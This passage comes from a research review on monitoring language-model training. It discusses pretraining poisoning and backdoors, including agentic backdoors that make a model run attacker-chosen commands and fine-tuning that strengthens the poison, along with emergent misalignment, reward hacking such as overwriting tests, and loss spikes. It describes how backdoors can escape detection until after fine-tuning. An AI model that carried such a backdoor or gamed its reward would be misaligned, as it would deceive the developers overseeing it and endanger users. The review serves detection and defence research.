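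Souly and colleagues also tracked when the behaviour appeared by adding the trigger to 300 test prompts during training and measuring how much this raised the perplexity of the model's output. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss per token, so gibberish has a high value. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeably degraded text, and with 250 or 500 poisoned documents the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. The backdoor appeared at similar fractions of the run in models of different sizes, most consistently with 500 documents. At any given fraction, all these models had processed the same number of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text.

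This leaves time for a warning. If a model needs more than 100 poisoned documents and 250 are spread evenly over the run, at least 40 percent of the run will pass before the backdoor works. By then, the training software will have computed losses on 100 poisoned documents. It is unclear whether those losses would look unusual, because the study's main results track the behaviour and not the losses.

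The rule that an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents probably doesn't hold for every attack. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to poisoning depended on its size and changed during training. It measured each poisoned model's loss on a clean validation set and on one containing the same kind of poison as the training data. A developer could build the poisoned set only after learning what the attack was.

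Backdoors can also fade when training continues on clean data. In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from its halfway checkpoint and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They then trained it on clean data for at least 1,700 steps, and the backdoor's success rate slowly fell from nearly 100 percent. Three mixtures of poisoned and clean data had all worked almost perfectly at first, but the success rate fell at different speeds for them. A successful test at one checkpoint therefore doesn't reliably predict how strong the backdoor will be in the finished model.

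A much larger poisoning attack can also have little effect on the usual curves. Bordt and Pawelczyk included one among the ten experiments in their OLMo-2 run. It changed 235 million tokens, or 0.11 percent of the data, which is about 560 times as much poisoned text as in the 250 documents. One of its two backdoors made the model repeat a significantly larger part of its prompts when the trigger was present. Yet all ten experiments together, which changed 1.8 percent of the data, had little effect on training dynamics or overall performance.

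### A backdoor that surfaces after fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this for agents, models that act by running commands on a computer. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. They then trained the models on clean data in three further stages: fine-tuning on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

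The researchers compared a rare trigger, which an attacker would have to place where the agent will read it, with an ordinary one that could occur in a user's own request. These are the success rates for the 4-billion-parameter model with the more effective type of poisoned document:

| Trigger | After fine-tuning on examples | After training on pairs | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
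| Ordinary | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

A prompt counts as a success here if the agent produces the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts. If every attempt, on any prompt, had the same chance of producing the command, a chance of about 8 percent would give a score of 92.7 percent. A developer who tried each prompt once could therefore see the behaviour on far fewer than 92.7 percent of prompts, even with the right trigger. Larger models were more vulnerable. With the ordinary trigger, the final success rate was 13.1 percent at 0.6 billion parameters and 51.9 percent at 1.7 billion.

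Right after pretraining, the success rate was low at every size. Hu and colleagues explain that the models had not yet learned the conversation format of the tests. The backdoor appeared once clean fine-tuning taught them the format. General benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor, since the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent after pretraining and the clean one averaged 58.3. A developer who tested the pretrained model, even with the right trigger, might have wrongly concluded that it was safe.

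The model had processed all the poisoned documents by the end of pretraining, so an alarm based on its losses on them could go off a full training stage before the behaviour appeared. Hu and colleagues consider checking an agent's commands before they run more promising, because a filter on the training data would have to catch nearly every poisoned document.

They also tested the rare trigger with much less poison. When 0.0005 percent of the data was poisoned, or 2,500 documents, the final success rate was 1.4 percent in a single run. Those documents contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the 2025 study. A behaviour that must persist through several more training stages may therefore need more poison than a simple one, although the two experiments differ in too many ways for a close comparison.

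### Clean examples that strengthen the poison

A developer who finds a suspicious group of examples might train a copy of the model on them alone to see what it learns. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, show that this can be misleading. They instructed Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer in German and had it write lists of numbers. The prompts all contained the same name, which served as the trigger, and the lists contained no German.

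When the researchers fine-tuned the original model on 5,000 of these lists, it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the model had written without the instruction, for prompts with other names or no name, the fine-tuned model answered in German for 72 percent of ordinary questions that contained the trigger and for none that didn't. The extra training steps don't explain the difference, because training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German. Training on 20 times as many poisoned lists produced German answers at most 4 percent of the time.

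This setup relies on subliminal learning, in which a trait passes between two copies of a model through unrelated data, but the effect also occurs without subliminal learning. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples of gaming a grading criterion, under a system prompt requesting this behaviour. After fine-tuning on these examples alone, 6.7 percent of the model's answers to general questions under that prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3 percent before fine-tuning. When a fifth of the examples were of this kind and the rest were clean, 15.7 percent of the answers were misaligned.

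The explanation they propose is that the poisoned lists always combine the trigger with the number task, so the data can't show which of the two goes with German. Fine-tuning favours small changes to the model, and linking German to the task takes a smaller change. The link then doesn't show on ordinary questions, which don't involve number lists. Clean lists contain the task without the trait, so they shift the association to the trigger. In a simple regression model, the share of the trait that appears on ordinary questions with the trigger is:

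L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the clean tasks are to the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The pull towards the original model has the same effect as adding a examples that contain only the task and c that contain only the trigger, all without the trait. With 5,000 poisoned examples, q = 1 and the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives:

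| Clean examples | Share of the trait |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 69% |
| 100,000 | 76% |

With unrelated clean data (q = 0), the share stays at 3 percent. This agrees with the experiment, in which replacing all the clean lists with general instructions produced no German answers. But the formula can't explain why 50,000 poisoned lists alone were enough for another model, Gemma-3-4b-it. Clarke and colleagues treat the formula as a simplified hypothesis.

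The finding is a problem for any method that scores examples one at a time. Training with the clean lists and training without them would produce two models, only one of which would have a backdoor. The loss on the poisoned lists could fall in much the same way for both, because a model can fit those lists by using either the task or the trigger.

Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining, so it is less certain that this happens there. Most of their experiments fine-tuned two fairly small language models. They also found that more clean data weakened the effect again once a batch contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. In the largest models of the 2025 study, 250 documents amounted to about one per billion tokens, or one in every 500 batches of the size used for Pythia. Most of the clean text in that study was probably also too different from the poison to have the same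 effect.

### Would susceptibilities reveal a backdoor?

Susceptibilities might distinguish two models that have the same losses but depend on different mechanisms, but apparently no one has published a test of them on a behaviour implanted in a language model. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) comes closest, since it treats backdoors as stand-ins for anomalous mechanisms and discusses susceptibilities as a related tool. *BackFlush* (2026) uses "backdoor susceptibility" in a different sense, to mean the tendency of a model with one backdoor to learn another more quickly. Its test compares the losses of a suspect model and a clean one on examples with a new, artificial trigger.

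A direct test could use pairs of small models that train on the same ordinary text in the same order. One model would also receive documents that link a trigger to a harmless behaviour. The other would receive the same documents with the triggers moved to unrelated text, so that it processes the same words but can't learn the link. The researchers would save frequent checkpoints and try the trigger on each one. They would measure the lead time of any early sign back from the first clear success.

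The Pythia cluster study computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens. A random sample of that size would contain about one poisoned token at the lowest share of poison that worked in the 2025 study, too few to find a cluster. It would contain about 870 at the 0.11 percent used by Bordt and Pawelczyk. The first test should therefore use a fairly large share of poison. For smaller shares, the researchers could use the logged training losses to pick out unusual documents and compute susceptibilities only for those.

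The people looking for the backdoor should not know its trigger or which model in each pair has learned it. They would set their alarm rule on separate clean runs, then count how many poisoned and how many clean models it flagged. For the poisoned models, they would also measure how long the alarm came before the behaviour appeared. They should run the same test on an alarm based only on token losses, because that alarm takes much less computation.

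An experiment on the number lists would take fewer resources. Researchers could fine-tune one model on the 5,000 poisoned lists and another on the same lists plus the clean ones, then compare the two models' losses and susceptibilities on the poisoned lists. If the susceptibilities differed in a way that recurred across seeds and identified the trigger, and the losses did not, then the susceptibilities would contain information about the backdoor that the losses lack.

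## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Training after pretraining uses far less data and far fewer steps. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned language models on 5,400 code examples in 43 steps, whereas pretraining a Pythia model takes 143,000. Even if a developer saves a checkpoint every five steps, more than a tenth of such a run passes between checkpoints, which leaves little time for an early warning. But there are few enough checkpoints that the developer can test each one thoroughly. If the run goes through the examples more than once, the software can also log each example's loss on every pass.

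Fine-tuning on examples still provides a correct next token at every position, but reinforcement learning does not, because the model writes the text itself and receives a score for it, called the reward. A loss computed on the model's own text would mostly measure how sure the model is of what it writes, and it could fall while the answers get worse.

### What a developer can still record

The reward rises both when the model gets better at the task and when it finds a flaw in the scoring, so a rising reward doesn't show which has happened. The distance from the starting model shows how much the model has changed. Developers usually measure it on the tokens the model writes, by averaging ln(probability now / probability under the starting model). A token whose probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.6 contributes 1.1 nats. The distance doesn't show what the model has learned, because a model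 that has learned to be polite can be as far from the starting model as one that has learned to cheat.

A probe set works during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as it does in pretraining, because a developer can compute the probability of any fixed text. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) used pairs of answers, one misaligned and one aligned, and measured how far fine-tuning shifted the model's preference towards the misaligned one. In each of three models, fine-tuned on medical, financial or sports advice, the preference shifted that way on nine of ten validation pairs. The paper tested finished models, but a developer could take the same measurement at every checkpoint. However, a model that was already misaligned had written the answers, so these pairs could be made only after someone had seen the behaviour.

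The remaining signals are the texts the model writes and its activations, the numbers that its layers compute as it reads.

### Emergent misalignment: what moves first

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that follows fine-tuning on a narrow task. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model's answers to unrelated questions then expressed a willingness to harm people.

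Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the point in training where this begins. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, fine-tuned copies on secure code for comparison, and scored 720 sentence completions from each model. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both random seeds. Across the seven runs that showed the effect, the last checkpoint without a significant difference from the secure copy came between steps 8 and 36. By then the models had learned 93 percent of the coding skill on average. (The paper gives a checkpoint spacing of five steps, yet every one of these steps is a multiple of four.)

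The narrow skill improved before the misalignment appeared. A developer could therefore stop training once the skill levels off, without needing to know what kind of misbehaviour might follow. This would be a poor alarm, because the skill also levels off in models that never become misaligned, and in one run the misalignment appeared when the model had only 75 percent of the skill. But stopping there as a precaution would give up little of the skill. The checkpoints judged safe may also be less safe than they look, because a small effect could fail to reach statistical significance.

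The evidence from training loss is less clear. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment usually rose as the loss on the narrow data fell. They tried several learning-rate schedules, but no run combined an equally low loss with much better behaviour. The two studies used mostly different models, and their results may still be compatible, since a skill score can level off while the loss keeps falling.

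Arnold and Lörch (2025) divided the change in behaviour into parts. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's summary, changes in style and persona peaked first, while alignment degraded last and its decline made up only about 3 percent of the total shift. A monitor that measured the total shift would therefore go off early, but it would also go off when harmless fine-tuning changed the model's style.

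Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) looked inside the network. In the set-up that *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) recreates, the original weights stay frozen and training changes only a rank-1 adapter, a small addition to one layer. Whatever the input, this adapter can only add a multiple of one vector to the layer's output, so researchers can track what it learns as a single direction. Turner and colleagues reported that this direction turned sharply during training and linked the turn to the change in behaviour. This helps date the change, but doesn't yet establish how far ahead of it, if at all, the turn could give warning.

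It is also hard to tell when the misaligned behaviour itself first appears in training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the answer depends on the judge, the threshold and the choice of prompts, because these affect the measured misalignment rate. The paper found no clear relationship between misalignment and model size across eight open models and 13 datasets, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67.

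### Following a trait through the activations

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, each track a single trait inside the model. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a written description of the trait. A program uses the description to elicit answers with and without the trait, averages the activations for each group and subtracts one average from the other to get the vector.

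Suppose a toy network has two activations that average (3, 1) with the trait and (1, 1) without it. The difference, (2, 0), gives the trait's direction, which lies along the first activation. If fine-tuning shifts the averages by (0.5, 4), the shift in the trait's direction is only 0.5, even though the activations changed much more overall.

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), by Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, extended this to seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Before fine-tuning, they extracted a direction for each trait. Every ten steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and recorded how far its average activity had moved in each direction. A statistical model fitted to checkpoints from earlier runs used the seven measurements to predict the rate of misaligned answers, and a prediction above 6 percent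 triggered an alarm.

They tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three new datasets. Of the 468 checkpoints, 217 really were above 6 percent:

| Measurement | Dangerous checkpoints missed (of 217) | Safe checkpoints flagged (of 251) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 4 | 5 |
| One persona vector for "evil" | 8 | 64 |
| Size of the shift in any direction | 52 | 5 |
| Training loss | 102 | 40 |

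Although misalignment tends to rise as the training loss falls, the loss is a poor indicator of misalignment here, probably because it also falls on harmless data. Predictions based on the seven traits are less affected by this problem. When Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned models on dangerous sports advice and on harmless answers to the same prompts, the harmless data moved one model 72 percent as far as the dangerous data did, but the predicted misalignment was only 21 percent as high.

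But the monitor gave almost no advance warning. In 24 runs that became dangerous, it went off at the checkpoint where the behaviour appeared in 16 runs, earlier in four and later in four. The average lead was 0.4 steps. All five false alarms came in runs that later crossed the threshold, so the few early warnings count as errors in the table.

This method also depends heavily on specifying which behaviour to look for. When Nghiem and colleagues replaced the seven traits with neutral ones such as humour and formality, the monitor missed 37 percent of dangerous checkpoints. It also needed examples of earlier dangerous runs, and it didn't always work under new conditions. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it missed every dangerous checkpoint until the researchers recalibrated it on that model. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began.

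### When the model learns to exploit its reward

Reward hacking means earning a high reward through a flaw in the scoring, for example by overwriting the tests that a program is supposed to pass. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a study of production-style reinforcement learning in which wider misalignment rose as the model learned to exploit its tests. A rising rate of hacking can therefore be a sign of wider misalignment, provided the developer can recognize the hacks. Because the two rose together, the study is better evidence that hacking can help detect misalignment than that it can help predict it.

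*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced the link in an open-source environment, with four or five runs for each condition. Misalignment was lower when the researchers closed the loopholes or used "inoculation prompting", in which the training prompt permits the hack. The comparison uses final checkpoints, so it confirms the effect but doesn't show when it emerges during training.

Models can learn reward hacking before reinforcement learning begins. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026) found that models learned it when as little as 1 percent of their fine-tuning examples contained it. Reinforcement learning then amplified the behavior and spread it to other kinds of task. A developer could search the fine-tuning data for hacks, or test the model for hacking before starting reinforcement learning.

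However, the starting rate of hacking doesn't show when hacking will take over. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, found that a model that hacked more often at the start could take longer to reach the onset, the point where half of its answers were hacks. The timing of the onset also depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers the model wrote for each problem.

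The number of answers per problem matters because training can only reward a hack that the model tries, and each rewarded hack makes the next one more likely. If a model hacks 1 percent of the time, the chance of at least one hack is 15 percent with 16 answers to a problem and 47 percent with 64.

SimHack simulates this process without training the model. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. It draws a batch of imaginary answers, updates the probabilities by a rule learned from earlier runs, and repeats. Deng and colleagues fitted the rule to ten runs of a 600-million-parameter model and used it to predict the onset of hacking in a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new training plans. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3 percent, or about 23 steps for an onset at step 200. Estimating the median from five real runs of the same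 plan gave an error of 23.5 percent. When they used the simulator to choose the order of the problems, training lasted 96.6 percent longer before hacking took over.

Like the formula for induction heads, the simulator gives a forecast before the run starts, but the developer must know nearly everything beforehand. The study covers two loopholes in coding problems, with a detector for each, and the new plans drew on the same pool of problems as the old runs. The simulator has three categories, so it can't predict a fourth kind of behaviour.

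### Searching the logs for an unknown shortcut

When a language model grades the answers, the flaw in the reward may be as vague as a bias toward self-praise. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built such flaws deliberately. They gave a 4-billion-parameter model its normal grade plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as certain words or a blessing. Because they recorded the grade and the bonus separately, they could see when the model began to exploit the bonus. This happened in six of eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478.

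The first 60 steps, before any hacking, gave a hint of when hacking would begin. The researchers used an odds ratio to compare how often the feature occurred in good and bad answers during those steps. If 20 percent of good answers and 10 percent of bad ones have the feature, the ratio is (0.2 / 0.8) / (0.1 / 0.9) = 2.25. On both datasets, hacking tended to begin earlier when the ratio was higher, presumably because training rewarded the feature along with the good answers. With six runs this is only suggestive, and computing the ratio requires knowing which feature to count.

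They also built an agent that didn't know the feature. It received the prompts, answers, scores and grading criteria from the whole run, compared early answers with late ones, proposed a shortcut and narrowed down when it began. The best version found all six onsets, five of them to within 16 steps of the reference. It placed the sixth 82 steps late, but that shortcut had spread so gradually that the estimate was still within the plausible range. Two simpler monitors that judged each step separately missed three of the six runs.

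This comes closer than anything else in this area to finding a behaviour that nobody had named, although the agent knew it was looking for reward hacking. It worked from logs that included the late answers, so it made its discoveries after the fact. A live version would have to compare the latest answers with earlier ones while the shortcut was still rare. All the runs compared also involved hacking, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

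*Hodoscope* (2026) looks for unusual patterns in what agents do, without using a list of misbehaviours. It compares groups of runs, such as one model's runs on different benchmarks, and led reviewers to a confirmed problem within the first four actions they read. This reduced the amount of reading by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with random sampling. Comparing checkpoints in the same way might help monitor training, but a person would still have to decide whether each unusual pattern was a problem.

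*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trained its classifier on a model fine-tuned entirely on hacking examples and on a benign model. The classifier tracks hacking within a single answer as the model writes it, rather than warning of hacking several training steps before it appears.

### Repairing a reward model with susceptibilities

A developer can also look for the flaw in the reward before the language model can exploit it. A reward model is a network that scores answers in place of a human rater. It trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and its loss on a pair is −ln σ(preferred score − rejected score). If the preferred answer scores one point higher, the reward model gives it a 73 percent chance of being better, and the loss is 0.31 nats. Preferred answers tend to be longer, so a reward model can lower its loss by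 scoring longer answers higher.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, applied susceptibilities to this problem, in the first use of patterning beyond small models and synthetic tasks. They trained a reward model based on Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on 74,508 pairs and tested it on RM-Bench. In that benchmark's Easy questions, the right answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the wrong one. In Normal questions the styles match, and in Hard questions the wrong answer is the longer or more heavily formatted one. The model was right on 87.6 percent of Easy comparisons but did worse than chance on Hard ones, at 42.4 percent.

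That gap exposed the reliance on surface cues, and the susceptibilities linked it to particular training pairs. Each susceptibility here estimates how the loss on one set of questions would respond if one training pair had more weight. The researchers then chose a target: a higher loss on Easy questions and a lower loss on Normal and Hard ones. If s is a pair's score for how well its susceptibilities match the target, after a correction for overlap between the three sets, its new weight is:

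weight = 1 + α × s

The strength α was 250. A pair that raises the Easy loss and lowers the Hard loss gains weight, and a pair with the opposite effect loses it. About 5 percent of the weights came out negative, and for those pairs the software swapped the preferred and rejected answers. The researchers then trained the reward model again on the reweighted pairs. They also tried a finer target, with separate goals for five kinds of question. These are percentages of correct choices, averaged over five seeds; RewardBench 2 is a separate test:

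| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Reweighted, simple target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Reweighted, finer target | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With the simple target, Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and Easy accuracy fell by almost as much, so the model relied less on style but did not improve overall. The Hard gain was 36 points on chat questions and almost zero on code. SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features inside the network without retraining, gained 10.3 points in its main version and 13.2 in a version tuned on RM-Bench questions, though these gains were measured on different reward models.

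The weights correlated only weakly with the difference in length (−0.23), and reweighting by length alone worked far worse, so the susceptibilities contained information beyond length.

The simple target did serious damage only on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, where Easy accuracy fell from 96.3 to 52.2 percent. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was pairs in which a full answer was preferred to a short refusal, since a penalty on length would affect these most. They found 2,112 such pairs, with an average weight of 0.27. When they reset those weights to 1 and trained again, the drop shrank from 44.1 to 13.3 points, and the gain on Hard questions remained. This is good evidence that the low weights caused much of the drop. It also shows a practical advantage of the method, since a person can read the pair behind each weight.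 The finer target avoided most of the damage without this change but did worse on RewardBench 2.

The same weights raised Hard accuracy on other Gemma 2 models by 16.0 points at 2 billion parameters and 13.6 at 27 billion, but by only 2.8 on Llama 3.1 8B. Reuse matters because estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours of computation on Nvidia B200 chips, and every new target requires another full training run.

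The results call for caution, partly because no test was fully independent. The researchers used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure success, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings. They also acknowledge that, as in the smaller experiments, the weight changes were too large for the theory and the sampler may not represent the region around the trained model well. Even with their much stronger pull back towards the checkpoint (γ = 50,000), the pull and the noise alone would let the weights move nearly four times as far as Ji and colleagues thought acceptable for Pythia-1B.

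Patterning requires a benchmark that measures the bias, even though nobody has to describe the bias in words, and RM-Bench was built because people already knew about length and formatting biases. The diagnosis also came from a finished reward model. Developers train the reward model before using it for reinforcement learning, so a diagnosis at that point could still come early enough to affect the language model's training. Wang and colleagues did not train a language model with the repaired reward model, so nobody knows yet whether the repair would have delayed or prevented reward hacking.

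## Loss spikes and other false alarms

Developers of large models already follow the training loss closely, mainly because it sometimes jumps. These jumps, called loss spikes, may pass within a few steps or ruin the training run. People watching for new mechanisms would use the same kind of curves, so they would need to avoid mistaking a spike, or a planned change in the training, for something the model has learned.

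The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describes a working loss monitor in *K2-Horizon* (2026), its report on six open models with up to 375 billion parameters. Every 30 minutes, a program reads the largest model's recent losses. If ten steps in a row have losses above 0.97 and at least one is above 1.2, it restarts the run from the last checkpoint before the trouble began. To count spikes afterwards, the team used a score:

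z = (loss − recent median) / typical deviation from that median

A spike begins when z exceeds 5. In one case, the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, which gives a z of 15 with a typical deviation of 0.012. The median hardly moves when a few losses are extreme, so a spike barely affects the baseline it is measured against.

### Scores that grow too large

An attention head gives each earlier position a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 67, 24 and 9 percent. If the scores grow to 20, 10 and 0, the first position gets more than 99.99 percent, and the head can no longer combine information from several positions. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) reports that this destabilized training in a 7-billion-parameter configuration. The scores kept growing, a few heads came to dominate, and eventually the gradient norm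 (the overall size of the gradient) spiked. A head computes its scores by multiplying vectors called queries and keys. Normalizing these vectors across a whole layer did not prevent the growth, but normalizing them separately for each head did.

According to *Knocking-Heads Attention* (2025), the developers of Kimi K2 also identified jumps in the scores of certain heads as the main cause of spikes. Their remedy, QK-Clip, acts after an update. It shrinks a head's query and key weights if the head's largest score exceeds a threshold (*Motif 3*, 2026). If the threshold were 100 and the score 200, multiplying both sets of weights by 0.71 would halve the score.

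In a log of per-token losses, this kind of failure would probably show first on tokens that depend on earlier text, such as repeated names, and common word pairs should be less affected. This is an inference from how attention works. If it is right, damage to a copying head could look like the reverse of learning to copy.

The model's last layer produces a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to individual tokens when these logits grow too large. At the peak of a spike in a 162-million-parameter model, the worst prediction had a loss of 610 nats, compared with 10.8 for guessing uniformly among the model's roughly 50,000 tokens. The text ended in "Command" and the correct next token was "ery", but the model gave "ible" a logit of 782. Replacing "Command" with a comma reduced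 the loss on "ery" to 12.7.

Skipping the 0.2 percent of tokens with the most abnormal losses was enough to remove the major spikes, but the model then learned less well. If each of those tokens had a loss of 100 nats, together they would raise the average loss by 0.2 nats. The researchers found no pattern in which tokens were affected, whereas a new mechanism should affect tokens that have something in common. However, they used unusually high learning rates to provoke the spikes, which mostly disappeared when the normalization layers had adjustable scales. Spikes in large runs may therefore look different.

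### An optimizer that overshoots

A spike can also form because an update is too large for the curvature of the loss. Suppose the loss is cw²/2 for a single weight w. Its slope is cw, so with a learning rate η each step gives:

new w = (1 − ηc) × w

With a learning rate η of 0.1 and curvature c of 19, each step multiplies the weight w by −0.9, so it settles towards zero. With c = 21, the factor is −1.1, so the weight overshoots further each time and the loss grows by 21 percent per step. The loss starts to grow when c exceeds 2/η. In a real network the curvature varies from place to place, so the weights can bounce out of a region of high curvature and settle in a flatter one. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) shows this with two weights. The loss rises tenfold within two steps, then the weights settle where the curvature is just below 2/η. Whether spikes in large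 runs form this way is still unknown.

Adam, the usual optimizer, may contribute to loss spikes. It divides each weight's update by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. At a common setting, this average keeps 99.9 percent of its old value at each step, so if gradients almost vanish for 1,000 steps, it falls to about 37 percent of its starting value. Updates can then become about 1.6 times as large for gradients of a given size. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) reports such a decline before each of seven spikes in a small transformer and finds that a faster-adapting average reduced the problem. *COPUS* (2026) attributes spikes that occur when batch size increases to a similar lag, in which the learning rate rises at once while the average still reflects the old gradients.

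An overshoot changes many weights at once, so it should raise the loss on many unrelated kinds of text. If the run recovers, most of those losses should return to their previous levels.

### Batches, rounding and hardware

An unusual batch can have a high loss even though the model hasn't changed, in which case the losses on a probe set stay the same. The update that follows may also damage the model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 models, says that repeated n-grams (short sequences that occur over and over) can lead to spikes. The developers filtered them out and also changed how they set the model's initial weights.

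Low-precision arithmetic can cause a slower failure. Most large runs do much of their calculation in bfloat16, a format with only eight significant binary digits. Neighbouring numbers are 1/16 apart between 8 and 16, but 4 apart between 512 and 1,024. Logits of 600 and 601 therefore both become 600, and the two tokens get equal probability when one should be 2.7 times as probable as the other.

Adam tends to make the average logit drift. This would be harmless in exact arithmetic, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Chen and colleagues trained 28-million-parameter models far longer than usual and found that rounding made the drift harmful. Runs with the lowest precision in the last layer failed first, runs with mixed precision failed later, and runs with full precision stayed stable with all five random seeds. Chen and colleagues call these failures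 "time-bomb spikes" because the loss looks normal for most of the run.

The rounding error in the logits grew by orders of magnitude before each failure, so it could give advance warning of a breakdown, though not of a new ability. A developer can measure it by recomputing the last layer at full precision. If this also removes a rise in the probe losses, rounding probably caused the rise. Remedies that keep the error small include z-loss, which PaLM's developers introduced to penalize large logits in the training loss, and using a simpler optimizer for the last layer only.

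Faulty hardware usually stops a run, but it can also corrupt a calculation without stopping the run. *OPT* (2022), which describes Meta's 175-billion-parameter model, reports that hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and over 100 replaced machines in two months. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists infrastructure problems among the frequent causes of spikes. A wrong calculation could produce almost any pattern of token losses. The best check is to repeat the step from the same checkpoint on other machines, but this needs software that gives identical results each time. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek built its software to do this, partly to make the numerical causes of spikes easier to find.

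### A broad rise or a lasting fall

The table summarizes how a probe set might help separate these cases. The row on output logits is based on Chen's observations, but most of the other rows are untested expectations.

| Event | Effect on probe-set losses | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| New mechanism | Lasting fall on related tokens, perhaps with a rise where the mechanism misleads | Write new texts of the same kind |
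| Attention scores too large | Rise on tokens that depend on context | Record each head's largest score |
| Output logits too large | Extreme rise on a few unrelated tokens | Record the size of the logits |
| Optimizer overshoot | Broad rise, then recovery | Record the size of the updates |
| Unusual batch | None, unless its update does damage | Compute the batch's loss on an earlier checkpoint |
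| Rounding error | Broad rise that shrinks at higher precision | Recompute the last layer |
| Faulty hardware | Almost any pattern | Repeat the step on other machines |

Recovery from a spike can look like learning. If the loss on repeated names rises from 2 nats to 5 and then returns to 2, a monitor that compares neighbouring checkpoints will record a fall of 3 nats on related tokens. The monitor should instead compare the recovered model with the last checkpoint before the spike. Tokens whose losses have not returned to their old levels are worth examining, especially if they form a recognizable group. A lasting rise in loss on such a group may mean that the model has lost a mechanism.

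### What happened in large runs

Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from 2022, had roughly 20 loss spikes. According to *COPUS*, PaLM's developers went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the data that seemed to trigger it. Chen and colleagues report that when the developers replayed the same batches from different checkpoints, the spikes did not recur, so the data alone could not have caused them. In Chen's own experiments, skipping batches only postponed the next spike.

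Other early training runs needed different fixes. When OPT's loss diverged, its developers lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. Early in training, they also found that clipping the gradient norm at 0.3 instead of 1.0 helped. Chen and colleagues list GLM-130B among the models whose developers changed the embedding or attention layers to improve stability.

*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on the Ling models, distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which can push test scores close to random guessing. When the Ling training software detects a spike, it cancels the update and puts the data back into a later batch. *K2-V2* (2025), on the predecessor of K2-Horizon, reports rolling the run back only for wide spikes.

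The K2-Horizon runs provide unusually good evidence about the role of data. The 3.7- and 36-billion-parameter models received the same batch at every step, and so did the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models:

| Model | Steps | Spikes in the final run | Spikes on discarded branches | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 |
| 36B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 |
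| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 |

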